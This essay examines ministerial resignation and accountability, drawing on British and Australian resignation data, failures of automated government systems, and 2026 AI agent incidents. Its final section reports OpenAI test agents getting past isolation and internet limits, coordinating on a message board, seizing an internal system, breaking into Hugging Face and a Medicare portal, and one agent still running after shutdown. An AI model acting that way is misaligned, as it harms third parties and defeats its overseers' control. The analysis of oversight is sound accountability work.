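The Spectator looked for ministers who had resigned over their officials' mistakes and found that Dugdale stood "almost alone". It rejected three earlier cases. Robert Lowe left in 1864 because he felt the Commons had impugned his honour, Ulster MPs drove out George Wyndham in 1905, and Austen Chamberlain went in 1917 after an inquiry had criticised his own conduct. Even Dugdale is a doubtful example, because he had taken the main decision over Crichel Down himself. *Responsible Government and Ministerial Responsibility* (Sutherland, 1991) found that ministers in Britain and Canada did not resign over officials' maladministration.

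Ministers never obeyed a strict rule, so the decline can't be that they have stopped obeying one. But fewer ministers may now resign over their departments' errors, or a smaller share of those who face calls to resign may do so.

### More resignations and many more survivors

*Ministerial Resignations 1945–97* (Dowding and Kang, 1998) was the first full count of post-war resignations, and it also covered the cases in which ministers stayed. Gita Subrahmanyam of the London School of Economics attributes five resignations between 1945 and 1979 to errors or poor performance, about one every seven years, and sixteen between 1979 and 2007, or one every 21 months. The number of paid government posts grew from about 80 in 1950 to about 110 in 2005, far too little to explain the difference. The numbers of resignations are small, and a few disputed cases could change them, but they don't support the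 idea that such resignations have died out.

Calls for resignation have increased too. Subrahmanyam counts three or four serious calls a year in the 1940s and 1950s, about five by the end of the 1980s, and about eleven after 1990. She thinks the press changed more than ministers did, because it now attacks them over things it used to ignore.

Resignations for all reasons rose from about 1.1 a year between 1945 and 1964 to about 3.7 a year under John Major and Tony Blair. In both periods there was roughly one resignation for every three calls to resign. The comparison is crude, since some ministers resign over policy before anyone has asked them to, but it shows no decline in resignations relative to calls. The number of calls that ministers survive has clearly grown, from two or three a year to about seven. Newspaper readers see far more ministers staying in office despite such calls than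 their grandparents did, which may be why so many believe that standards have fallen.

### Which calls succeeded

The most detailed British study, *The Impact of Individual and Collective Performance on Ministerial Tenure* (Berlinski, Dewan and Dowding, 2009), covers 1945 to 1997. It records a "resignation call" whenever somebody in Parliament, the press or an outside organization suggested that a minister should go. It also includes reports that a minister was "in difficulty" or should "consider his position". Repeated demands over the same issue counted once, unless damaging new information came out.

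The data come from a year-by-year search of The Times. A check of other newspapers for the later years found very few cases that it had missed. But a department could treat thousands of people badly without appearing in the data, as long as no MP or journalist complained publicly.

Berlinski and colleagues found 225 calls for resignation, aimed at 158 ministers. They counted ministers separately in each government, which gave 2,220 spells in office, so about 93% of spells passed without a call. About half of the calls, 111, were about policy failures or problems in running a department. Only 28 were about personal or financial misconduct.

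Comparing these calls with Subrahmanyam's resignations for the same years gives a rough success rate for each kind.

| Reason | Calls, 1945–97 | Resignations, 1945–97 | Resignations per 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departmental error or poor performance | 111 | 16 | 14 |
| Disagreement over policy | 70 | 43 | 61 |
| Scandal and other reasons | 44 | 28 | 64 |

Departmental failure was the most common reason for demanding a resignation and the least likely to produce one. The two sets of figures may not classify every case the same way, and some ministers resigned without anyone calling for it. The high figure for policy is also partly misleading, because ministers who disagree with the government often choose to leave. But the gap between 14 and 64 is too wide for small differences in classification to explain.

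This record suggests that the minister in the benefits example would have had about a one-in-seven chance of losing the job after a call to resign. A threat that weak would do little to encourage care. In the worked example, careful oversight reduced an office-holder's expected loss by 6 when every serious harm led to them losing the job. If only one harm in seven did, oversight would reduce the expected loss by less than 1, which is smaller than the burden of the oversight itself, 3.

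The low resignation rate could mean either that prime ministers protected ministers who were at fault, or that they looked into each case and correctly kept those who weren't. Nobody recorded which ministers had supervised their departments badly, so the figures are as consistent with a well-run fault-based rule as with no rule at all.

### How a call affects a minister's survival

Of the ministers who faced one call to resign, 48% eventually resigned, on average 22 months later. Of those who faced two, 63% resigned after the second, on average two months later. Because ministers who face no calls also leave, Berlinski and colleagues used a proportional hazard model to estimate how much a call affected a minister's risk of leaving.

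The hazard is the chance that a minister who has lasted until a given day will leave on that day. It can rise and fall during the life of a government. The model assumes that a call to resign multiplies the hazard by the same factor whenever it comes. It estimates that factor by comparing each minister who left with those who had served just as long and were still in office. If a minister is still serving when the government ends, the model records only that the minister lasted until then, so an election defeat does not count as a sacking.

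The researchers controlled for ministers' age, sex, education, rank and experience, the size of the government's majority, and who was prime minister. A first call for a minister to resign roughly doubled the chance of leaving in a given month. If 1% of ministers without a call left, about 2% of similar ministers with one call would. A second call multiplied that higher chance by about seven. Berlinski and colleagues describe this as a "two-strike rule", much like the one Dewan and Myatt had assumed in their model of scandals.

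Weak ministers may attract calls to resign and might have left early anyway, so the researchers also compared the same people's time in different governments. The estimated effect of calls against an individual then became too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and the researchers concede that they cannot be certain calls matter independently of who receives them.

Berlinski and colleagues also compared the years before and after 1970. When nobody else in the government had yet faced a call to resign, a minister's first call doubled the hazard of leaving office in the earlier period but raised it by only about a third in the later one. This is weak evidence of decline, because the later estimate is too uncertain to rule out a much larger effect and a second call seems to have become more dangerous. They conclude that greater media attention did not drastically change how prime ministers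 responded.

### Safety in numbers

A minister's survival in office also depended on how colleagues were doing. Each resignation call against anyone in the government reduced every minister's risk of losing office by 3% to 18%, depending on the version of the model. Berlinski and colleagues think prime ministers judge ministers against one another, in line with Holmström's principle, because a shock such as a jump in the oil price can cause trouble in several departments at once.

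The protection was weaker for ministers who faced calls to resign themselves. When a minister received the government's first call, the minister's hazard rose by about a third, though an increase that small could be due to chance. The hazard doubled if the call was the government's tenth and rose sixfold if it was the thirtieth. A second call against the same minister raised the hazard about eightfold, however many calls the government had received.

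Other explanations are possible. Calls for resignation can only accumulate as a government gets older, so their effect is hard to separate from the effect of age. A prime minister who has already lost several people may also be short of replacements, as in Dewan and Myatt's talent-pool model.

Comparing ministers with one another can also protect them when all of them were careless. If ten ministers had approved the same AI model without asking for a trial, and it failed in every department, none would look worse than the rest.

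### Reshuffles and short tenures

Prime ministers often wait months to move a failing minister, until the newspapers have lost interest. Berlinski and colleagues count leaving the government in a reshuffle as a departure, so their hazard estimates include these delayed dismissals, which a simple list of resignations omits. Neither method shows why a minister left. Anthony King and Nicholas Allen point out in *‘Off With Their Heads’* (2010) that prime ministers say very little about why they dismiss people and may not always be clear about the reasons themselves. Besides competence, prime ministers consider a minister's political usefulness, performance in public and agreement with their own views.

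Ministers change posts often, which makes it even harder to match a minister to a failure. The nineteen government terms between 1945 and 1997 lasted 32 months on average, counting a change of prime minister as the end of a term, and a minister could hold more than one post within one term. The Institute for Government's *Ministers resigning from government* reports that over half of all ministers left or changed roles in the reshuffle after Angela Rayner, the deputy prime minister, resigned in September 2025. A department that had started using an AI agent that summer could easily have had a new minister by the autumn.

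The Institute for Government has tracked resignations outside reshuffles from 1979 to January 2026. Boris Johnson lost 48 ministers, more than any other prime minister in that period. As many as 30 of them left within five days in July 2022, which made his position untenable. Keir Starmer had lost 11 by January 2026, the second-highest number for any recent prime minister at that stage. Neither total is much evidence of how ministers take responsibility for their departments, and most of the ministers who left Johnson's government were trying to remove him.

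The Institute for Government gives three broad reasons why ministers resign: disagreement with policy, a breach of the ministerial code or another ethical failing, and personal circumstances. It does not list a serious failure by the department. Even in ethics cases, a finding of fault does not determine who leaves. Tulip Siddiq resigned as a Treasury minister in 2025 although the prime minister's adviser had found no breach of the code. Priti Patel stayed as home secretary in 2020 after an investigation found that she had broken it.

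### Starting from the failures

Counts of resignations and calls for them start with cases the press noticed. Anthony King and Ivor Crewe instead chose cases by the damage done, examining in *The Blunders of Our Governments* the biggest failures of domestic policy and administration between 1979 and 2010, from the poll tax to the identity card scheme. According to Colin Munro on the University of London's law blog, they concluded that most of the ministers who could be identified as responsible "survive politically and prosper".

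This is better evidence about accountability than any list of resignations, because it includes ministers whom nobody asked to leave. But King and Crewe chose the blunders with hindsight, and a policy that looks absurd twenty years later may have looked sensible to the prime minister deciding whether to keep its author. Some ministers may also have been at fault only for believing what everyone around them believed. Still, if ministers can waste large sums and be promoted, the threat of resignation has probably not made them much more careful.

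### Australia

The same complaint about decline is common in Australia, which inherited the Westminster convention. In 2007 two former prime ministers, Gough Whitlam and Malcolm Fraser, criticised John Howard's government in a letter to a newspaper, writing that ministers no longer resigned, "no matter how grave their failings may be".

Dowding and Lewis tested the claim with Adam Packer in a chapter of *Ministerial careers and accountability in the Australian Commonwealth government* (2012). They collected calls for resignation from three newspapers between 1949 and 2010 and kept only those the media discussed over at least two days. The number of calls rose, and so did the number of ministers who survived them, but resignations followed no clear trend. This differs a little from Britain, where resignations increased as well.

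Allowing for time in office, Whitlam's own ministers had faced calls to resign just as often as Howard's. When faced with such calls, Howard's ministers resigned in a larger share of cases than those of his predecessor Paul Keating, or of Robert Menzies, who governed for most of the 1950s and 1960s. Political scientists have called this share the "honour ratio". Dowding and Lewis warn against reading much into it, because the numbers are small and some calls are mischievous. An opposition can lower any government's ratio by demanding resignations every week.

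Australian ministers were most likely to resign over money, sometimes over small sums. One resigned because an election candidate had received $500 in expenses at the minister's office, and the minister was cleared six weeks later. Few ministers resigned over poor performance, although opponents often called for them to. Dowding and Lewis think these opponents rarely expect the minister to resign and mainly want their criticism in the news.

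A $500 payment is easy to understand, and a minister either knew about it or did not. Poor supervision of a large department or an AI agent is much harder to prove. A resignation rule that relied on public pressure might therefore remove one director over a train ticket and keep another who ignored a trial report.

### What a resignation does for the government

Prime ministers may still gain from letting a minister go. Dewan and Dowding (2005), in *The Corrective Effect of Ministerial Resignations on Government Popularity*, asked whether a resignation repairs the damage a controversy does in the polls. Simply comparing the polls after ministers leave and after they stay would make resignations look harmful even if they helped, because prime ministers are more likely to give up a minister when the controversy is already hurting them.

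To address this, Dewan and Dowding used the minister's age as an instrument. They assumed that age affects whether a minister resigns but has no other effect on the government's popularity. If that is right, any differences in popularity associated with ministers' ages must come from the resignations. They found that a resignation raises the government's popularity, after allowing for the harm done by the issue itself. The assumption is open to question, since voters might forgive a newcomer's mistake more readily than the same mistake by a veteran.

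After Liam Fox resigned as defence secretary in 2011, Torun Dewan described how such controversies usually unfold. Prime ministers wait while it is unclear whether a controversy is hurting them. If the press pursues it into a second week and the polls fall, the minister leaves office, and the government's popularity normally returns to its earlier level.

This supports the claim that resignations restore trust, at least in the government as a whole. The 4,000 claimants in the benefits example could still distrust the agency while the government's poll ratings recovered. A fall in the polls is also poor evidence of how well anyone supervised a department, so the ministers who resign may not be the ones at fault.

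Popularity is also a poor guide to whether a department has improved. Huber and Martinez Gallardo (2008) argue that the effect of ministerial turnover on performance should depend on why ministers leave, since a change of minister can bring new ideas or merely reflect infighting. The British and Australian counts record departures, calls for resignation and poll ratings, but not whether departments then made fewer mistakes. To find that out for a benefits agency, researchers would need to compare the change in wrongful suspensions after its minister resigned with the change at similar agencies whose ministers stayed.

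## Who left office after automated government systems failed

Governments automated decisions long before they had AI agents, and some of those systems harmed far more people than the 4,000 in the benefits example. Four well-documented failures come from the Netherlands, Australia and Britain. Like King and Crewe's blunders, they are known for the harm they did rather than for resignations, so they include cases where ministers stayed in office. They can't represent failures that nobody has uncovered.

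### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim a childcare allowance. From 2013 the tax authority, which paid it, used a self-learning model to score claims for risk, and officials checked the highest-scoring claims by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model treated foreign nationality as a risk factor and gave officials no reasons for a high score.

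The model only helped choose whom to check, and the ruinous bills came from how the tax authority interpreted a 2005 law. Parents who could not prove they had paid a few hundred euros of their own share had to repay the whole year's allowance, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. Officials also wrongly treated many of them as fraudsters and refused them a repayment plan. When the cabinet fell in 2021, the usual estimate was about 26,000 affected parents. The government has since recognised more than 40,000.

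Many people had contributed. Parliament passed the law, and the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of it until October 2019. Ministers had demanded a harder line after fraud by Bulgarian gangs came to light in 2013, and Mark Rutte, prime minister since 2010, chaired the ministerial committee on fraud. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in a 2017 memo that the authority had treated parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice.

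Menno Snel, the junior finance minister in charge of benefits, resigned in December 2019 after MPs criticised his slow compensation of parents and his incomplete answers. He had held the post for only two years. A year later a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed ministers, officials, Parliament and the courts. Lodewijk Asscher, who had been social affairs minister from 2012 to 2017, resigned as Labour Party leader on 14 January 2021, and the whole cabinet resigned the next day. Eric Wiebes, Snel's predecessor and by then the economics minister, left at once. The others stayed on as caretakers.

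Rutte stayed in office throughout. An election was already due in March, and his party won it with one seat more than before. After record-long negotiations, the same four parties formed another government under him in January 2022, and he remained prime minister until July 2024. The resignation therefore did him almost no harm, and it is hard to argue that it deterred anybody. It did acknowledge, as formally as a cabinet can, that the state had wronged these parents.

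The cabinet's resignation did not bring the wronged parents money sooner. The government had already promised each of them €30,000 in December 2020, days after the committee reported and more than three weeks before the cabinet resigned. Thousands of parents were still waiting for a final settlement years later. Snel's departure is more likely to have helped, because the government replaced him with two junior ministers and made one of them, Alexandra van Huffelen, responsible for benefits. At the end of 2024 that responsibility passed to Palmen, who had written the ignored memo.

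Oversight of government algorithms also improved. The government opened a public register of them in December 2022, and the data protection authority began coordinating their supervision in January 2023. But Rutte and the same four parties made those changes, so the scandal is more likely than the resignation to have caused them. In 2024 a second parliamentary inquiry warned that such an injustice could happen again.

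### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme tried to recover benefits supposedly paid in error. The Royal Commission that investigated it explained the method in an overview reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Software compared the income people had declared each fortnight with the yearly income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two did not match and the person gave no satisfactory explanation, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment and treated any resulting overpayment as a debt.

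Suppose somebody earned A$13,000 in six months and spent the next six months out of work and on benefits. If the employer had reported the whole year as the period of employment, the software would spread the earnings across all of it at A$500 a fortnight, including the months without work. The law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight, so a debt calculated this way could be entirely false.

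Officials had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the claimant and, if necessary, the employer. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 letters a week. It deliberately left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would reply online. Only about 40% of people had made contact during the pilots, so the department could have expected most debts to be based on a failure to reply, like the suspensions in the benefits example. By late January 2017 averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had dealt with.

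Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, authorised further work on the idea in February 2015. The paper he signed warned that the idea would need a change in the law. The proposal he took to a cabinet committee the next month did not mention averaging and said that no legal change was needed, and the committee approved it.

By January 2017 the press had reported many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts. Ministers and officials defended the scheme for almost three more years. They abandoned it in November 2019, after two court challenges and advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, that averages alone could not prove a debt. In 2020 the government, by then led by Morrison as prime minister, announced that it would refund the money people had paid, which came to A$746 million for about 381,000 people, and cancel a further A$1.75 billion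 of debts.

#### What happened to the ministers

No minister resigned from the government over Robodebt. The government lost the 2022 election, and its successor set up the Royal Commission. Alan Tudge and Stuart Robert, both former ministers for human services, left Parliament in 2023 while in opposition, and neither gave Robodebt as the reason.

Tudge and Robert had both pointed to the cabinet to explain their conduct. Tudge said the scheme was based on cabinet decisions he "didn't have the authority to overturn" (The New Daily, 2023). Robert cited cabinet solidarity to explain his public statements about the accuracy of the debts, according to the minister speaking in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Morrison, who had taken the proposal to cabinet, said he had relied on his officials.

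Two inquiries disagreed about Morrison. The Royal Commission found in July 2023 that he had "failed to meet his ministerial responsibility" to ensure that the proposal was lawful and that cabinet understood it. It said he should have asked why the warning about the law had disappeared. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* rejected that criticism. The proposal was one of 51 in his portfolio's budget submission, and the heads of both departments had vouched for it. Ministers worked mainly from summaries and paid little attention to the attached documents. If Morrison had asked, officials would probably have told him that they now better understood how the scheme complied with the law.

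The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that a minister answers for a department's failings, but held that this does not make the minister personally at fault. It was looking for corruption, so its clearing of Morrison is little evidence of how well he supervised his department. Its finding that he could not have been expected to notice the problem matters more. It describes cabinet ministers as being in a similar position to the caseworker with two minutes for 200 names. But ministers, unlike the caseworker, could have changed the procedure by insisting on separate legal advice for any scheme that demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people.

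Officials were also partly responsible for ministers' ignorance. Mulgan (2024), in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, describes senior officials who discouraged bad news and misled ministers about the law out of misplaced eagerness to please. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* argues that ministers can now escape responsibility by saying "I was not advised". That excuse would be weaker if ministers had to show that they had asked for advice.

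#### What happened to the officials

In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Advisers recommended reprimands, fines and demotions for the four who still worked for the government, though one retired first. The other eight had already left, so nobody could discipline them.

Two former heads of the Department of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, accounted for 25 of the breaches. Campbell ran the department when the scheme began, later headed two others, and resigned from a defence advisory post two weeks after the Royal Commission reported. Leon took over in 2017 and lost her post when Morrison's government abolished the department in early 2020. The investigators found that Campbell failed to get legal advice or respond properly to criticism, and that Leon was slow to pass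 on the Solicitor-General's advice and to stop the averaging. The only formal consequence was that for five years both had to disclose the findings if asked when seeking public service work.

Leaving office protected these officials from a penalty, whereas a resignation rule treats leaving as the penalty. In August 2024, Parliament had to change the law to make clear that the commissioner could investigate former agency heads. The commissioner also set a stricter standard for officials than the one that cleared Morrison: "Simply saying ‘but I wasn’t told’ does not cut it."

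The anti-corruption investigation found that two other officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had misled another department while the proposal was being prepared in 2015, and in 2017 Serena Wilson had misled the Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government. Both had retired. Neither will face prosecution on these findings, because important admissions they made to the investigators cannot be used as evidence in a criminal court.

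Missing records made it harder to establish whether others were at fault. Over the summer holiday of 2016–17, three acting heads at Human Services recommended asking for independent advice on whether the scheme was legal. Mulgan notes that there is no record of how the returning leaders overturned this recommendation. Such gaps can protect careless people, as in the worked example.

#### Compensation and new rules

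Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* puts the class action's first payout, in 2022, at about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered new evidence, which lawyers used to reopen the case. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The heading of the judgment by Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, lists "ministerial incompetence" among its subjects. That is harsher than anything the anti-corruption investigators wrote about Morrison, although the judge was approving a settlement, not deciding a trial.

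The government had tightened the rules on legal advice for budget proposals by February 2026, but it was slower to regulate automation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had proposed a body to audit automated systems and a consistent legal framework for their decisions, with a clear route of appeal and rules that independent experts could examine. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported in July 2026 that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* in September because the framework still did not exist.

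### England's exam grades in 2020

When the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled that summer's exams. He told Ofqual, the exam regulator, to keep the spread of grades similar to previous years. Teachers predicted each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. For larger classes, Ofqual's algorithm worked out how many of each grade a school should get, mainly from its recent results, and assigned them in order of rank. The teachers' predicted grades had no direct effect in these classes.

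If one in twenty chemistry students at a school had usually failed, the algorithm tended to fail the lowest-ranked student in a class of twenty. It adjusted for the class's earlier exam results, but not for whether that particular student deserved to pass. For very small classes, which were more common in private schools, it used the teachers' predictions, which were generally more generous.

On 13 August students learned that the algorithm had lowered about 39%, or roughly 280,000, of the A-level grades their teachers had predicted. Some lost university places. After four days of protests the government let students keep the teachers' grade if it was higher.

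Sally Collier, Ofqual's chief executive, resigned on 25 August. The next day the government announced that Jonathan Slater, the top official at the Department for Education, would leave because the prime minister, Boris Johnson, wanted "fresh official leadership". Durrant's *Prime minister needs to clarify whether he still believes in ministerial accountability* objects that officials cannot give their side in public and that removing one does not end a minister's responsibility. Williamson stayed for another year, until Johnson dropped him in a reshuffle.

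The two departures could not have sped up redress, since students already had their new grades. The next year, teachers decided the grades, and Williamson told MPs that he would trust teachers rather than algorithms. He had himself asked for a stable spread of grades, so the change is some evidence that a minister who stays can learn from a failure, although this was the easiest lesson to draw after such a public defeat.

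### The Post Office

From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Software faults made it look as if money was missing. The Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmasters who ran the branches and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. In July 2025, in the first volume of its report, the public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams said that about 1,000 people across the United Kingdom had been convicted on the basis of Horizon data, about 10,000 were eligible for redress, and at least 13 may have killed themselves. It found that senior staff knew, or should have known, that the system could make errors, while the Post Office kept up the fiction that its data was always accurate.

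Paula Vennells joined the Post Office in 2007, when Horizon was already running, and became chief executive in 2012. She left in 2019 while subpostmasters were suing the company, shortly after receiving an honour for her services to it. That December, the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls. She gave up the honour in January 2024, after a television drama made the case famous. Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions that May, which her departure five years earlier had done nothing to speed up.

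### The years between approval and exposure

In three of these cases, most of the people who approved the system had left their posts before the public learned of its faults. Morrison left the social services ministry in September 2015, sixteen months before Robodebt became a scandal, and was promoted twice. Snel inherited a risk model that was four years old. Few ministers keep a post that long, so a rule that removes whoever holds the post when the failure becomes public will often miss the person who approved the system.

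But those who inherited a system could still be to blame. Leon delayed acting on legal advice, and the Post Office under Vennells kept defending Horizon in court. Both had the chance to stop a harmful system and did not, and for the people harmed in those years, that failure mattered as much as the original approval. A fair rule would therefore depend on what warnings an office-holder had received and how long the system ran afterwards.

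The delay doesn't fully explain who left office. In England the failure came out within five months, while everyone who had shaped the grading was still in post, yet the minister kept his job and two officials lost theirs. Rutte had been prime minister throughout the worst years of the Dutch scandal. When a failure comes out quickly, the right person can still be held to account, but the prime minister decides whom to keep.

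### Blaming the system

A week after the exam grades were reversed, Johnson told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had nearly derailed their results. Ofqual had designed the algorithm to stop grades rising, as Williamson had asked, and it had done so. By calling it a mutant, Johnson presented a policy as a technical accident. Ministers had used the distinction between policy and operations in the same way over prison escapes.

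The other cases fit this pattern less closely. Australian ministers did not blame the software; they said first that nothing important had changed, and later that nobody had told them the system was unlawful. Automation still helped them, because no official had to decide, or justify deciding, that a particular person owed money. It also helped them that one department was responsible for social security policy and another for delivering it. Mulgan thinks policy and delivery cannot be clearly separated.

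Dutch officials blamed the law, which they said left them no choice. The Post Office instead insisted that the computer was right and let the subpostmasters take the blame, which makes them an extreme case of Elish's moral crumple zone. Organizations seem to blame or defend their software depending on which protects the people in charge.

### Whether the departures helped

Of the departures in the four cases, only Snel's plausibly improved redress, because it led to a minister with more time for the problem. Elsewhere the main remedies came from court cases, inquiries and public anger. The fear of losing office may have done more to secure redress than actual departures did, since the Dutch government promised its €30,000 when it was under threat, and Williamson gave way within four days. But embarrassment or a wish to put things right could also explain either decision.

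In the table, "exposure" means the point at which a government or court accepted that the system had been wrong.

| | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt | England's exam grades | Post Office Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the system did | Picked out claims for fraud checks, after which officials demanded whole allowances back | Turned averaged yearly income into debts | Set grades from schools' past results and teachers' rankings | Showed shortfalls that did not exist |
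| People harmed | More than 40,000 parents | About 381,000 people due refunds | Students with about 280,000 lowered grades | About 1,000 people convicted and thousands more who lost money |
| Who approved it | Parliament passed the law; the tax authority adopted the model | A cabinet committee, on Morrison's proposal | Ofqual, on Williamson's instructions | The Post Office and the government of the day |
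| Time from launch to exposure | About six years from the model's launch | More than four years | Days after the results, five months after the instructions | Twenty years |
| In post at exposure | Snel and Rutte | Robert and Leon, with Morrison as prime minister | Williamson, Collier and Slater | Nick Read, Vennells's successor |
| Who left | Snel in 2019; the cabinet in 2021, though Rutte returned | No minister; Leon in 2020 and Campbell in 2023 | Collier and Slater | Vennells, before the main judgment |
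| Ground for leaving | Snel's handling of the scandal; the cabinet's political responsibility | Leon's department was abolished; Campbell resigned after the Royal Commission's criticism | New leadership | No admission of fault over Horizon |
| Main source of redress | Press, MPs and a parliamentary inquiry | Court cases and the Royal Commission | Protests | Court cases, a television drama and an Act of Parliament |

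## Who has answered for AI failures since 2025

Three of those four automated systems ran for years before a government or court accepted that they were wrong. The best-documented failures of AI agents happened in 2026 and were discovered within months, so the people who had approved the work had much less time to move to other jobs.

OpenAI had both built and was running the agents in the incidents that drew the most attention, so it could not blame a separate supplier or operator. In the benefits example, the agency could blame its supplier's model, and the supplier could blame the agency's instructions.

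### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. Hundreds of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for answers to the test, and they obtained some private data.

OpenAI published its own account of the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's disclosures to reconstruct what the company's staff knew and decided over 64 days.

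| Date in 2026 | What people knew or did |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission, but did not stop the work |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert led researchers to the agents' message board; staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Another alert showed that agents had taken control of an internal system |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarted the tests after partial repairs |
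| 10–13 July | About 700 agents took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face made the intrusion public |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents, told Hugging Face and announced it |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shut down the research models, and found the last one still running on 29 July |

OpenAI admitted its part a day after discovering it, but that discovery came eight weeks after the first warning. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. The leaders who handled the 5 July alert did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating, although others in the company had seen signs of it in May and June.

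This is the problem of many hands again, inside a single company. OpenAI's account does not identify who advised in June that the test could go on or who allowed the restart in July. A fault-based rule would need those names, but it should also cover failures of oversight. An executive who never heard about the June advice could still be at fault for an arrangement in which nobody had to pass such advice upwards.

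OpenAI's changes suggest that the arrangement was poor. The company promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Staff now have 30 minutes to establish that an alert of the most severe kind is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company also paused some training, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI lost money and time through these measures, but no particular person was penalized by them.

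OpenAI's leaders were slow to explain themselves in person. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July because the company was still investigating. Two days later Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published a technical report a month later, and the accompanying account lists only "OpenAI" as its author.

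On the same day, two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of how the models had behaved. METR acknowledged that it did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation had worked. A board would need evidence on both before deciding whether an executive should leave.

### The Australian websites

While searching its records after the July incident, OpenAI found that another agent had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The agent had been researching medical spending. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

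The breach happened on 18 June, US time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cites documents tabled in the Australian Parliament showing that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. The company did not tell Services Australia, which runs Medicare, until 10 September, 84 days after the breach and four weeks after recording it.

OpenAI reported the incident in a five-paragraph email, signed "Best", to an inbox for public tip-offs, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting. Staff at Services Australia first looked at the email the next day, and the prime minister's office did not hear about it until nine days after OpenAI sent it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September. He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian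 prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

OpenAI apologised in writing on 28 September. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised in person to a committee of the Australian Parliament in Sydney. "We should have handled our responsibilities better," he said (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, but conceded that it should have passed on what it knew. He promised immediate notice of any future breach and a review of tests going back to November 2025.

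Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to attend, and an Australian committee has no practical way to make an executive in the United States do so. Pearlman thought Kwon was senior enough to show that the company was serious, but that Altman would have drawn far more attention. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) reports that Albanese had already told Altman of his "extreme concern". A separate Senate inquiry had also asked Altman to appear.

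Sending Kwon was not in itself an evasion, since British departments also send junior ministers to answer questions. But if the House of Commons is dissatisfied with a junior minister, it can keep pressing for the senior one, who sits in Parliament and depends on its support. In Bovens's terms, the Australian committee was a forum that could ask questions and pass judgement, but it could impose almost no consequences on Altman, who depends on OpenAI's board.

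Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email. OpenAI deserves credit for that disclosure, which is the kind that strict answerability discourages. A rule that punished the four-week delay would have encouraged disclosure.

The Australian government had to answer too, although none of its own AI agents was involved. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, gave Parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November after a senator asked for them. They showed how slowly her officials had passed on the warning.

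### Lawsuits and official inquiries

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a New York non-profit, made the first attempt to have a court hold OpenAI to account when it sued the company in San Francisco on 29 September. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face*, the non-profit wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission. It does not ask for damages, and Hugging Face is not a party to the suit. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

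The claim relies partly on a California law that bars a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm on its own. The non-profit still has to prove its case, including that it has suffered enough to have a right to sue. Even if it wins, the order would bind the company but would not remove any executive.

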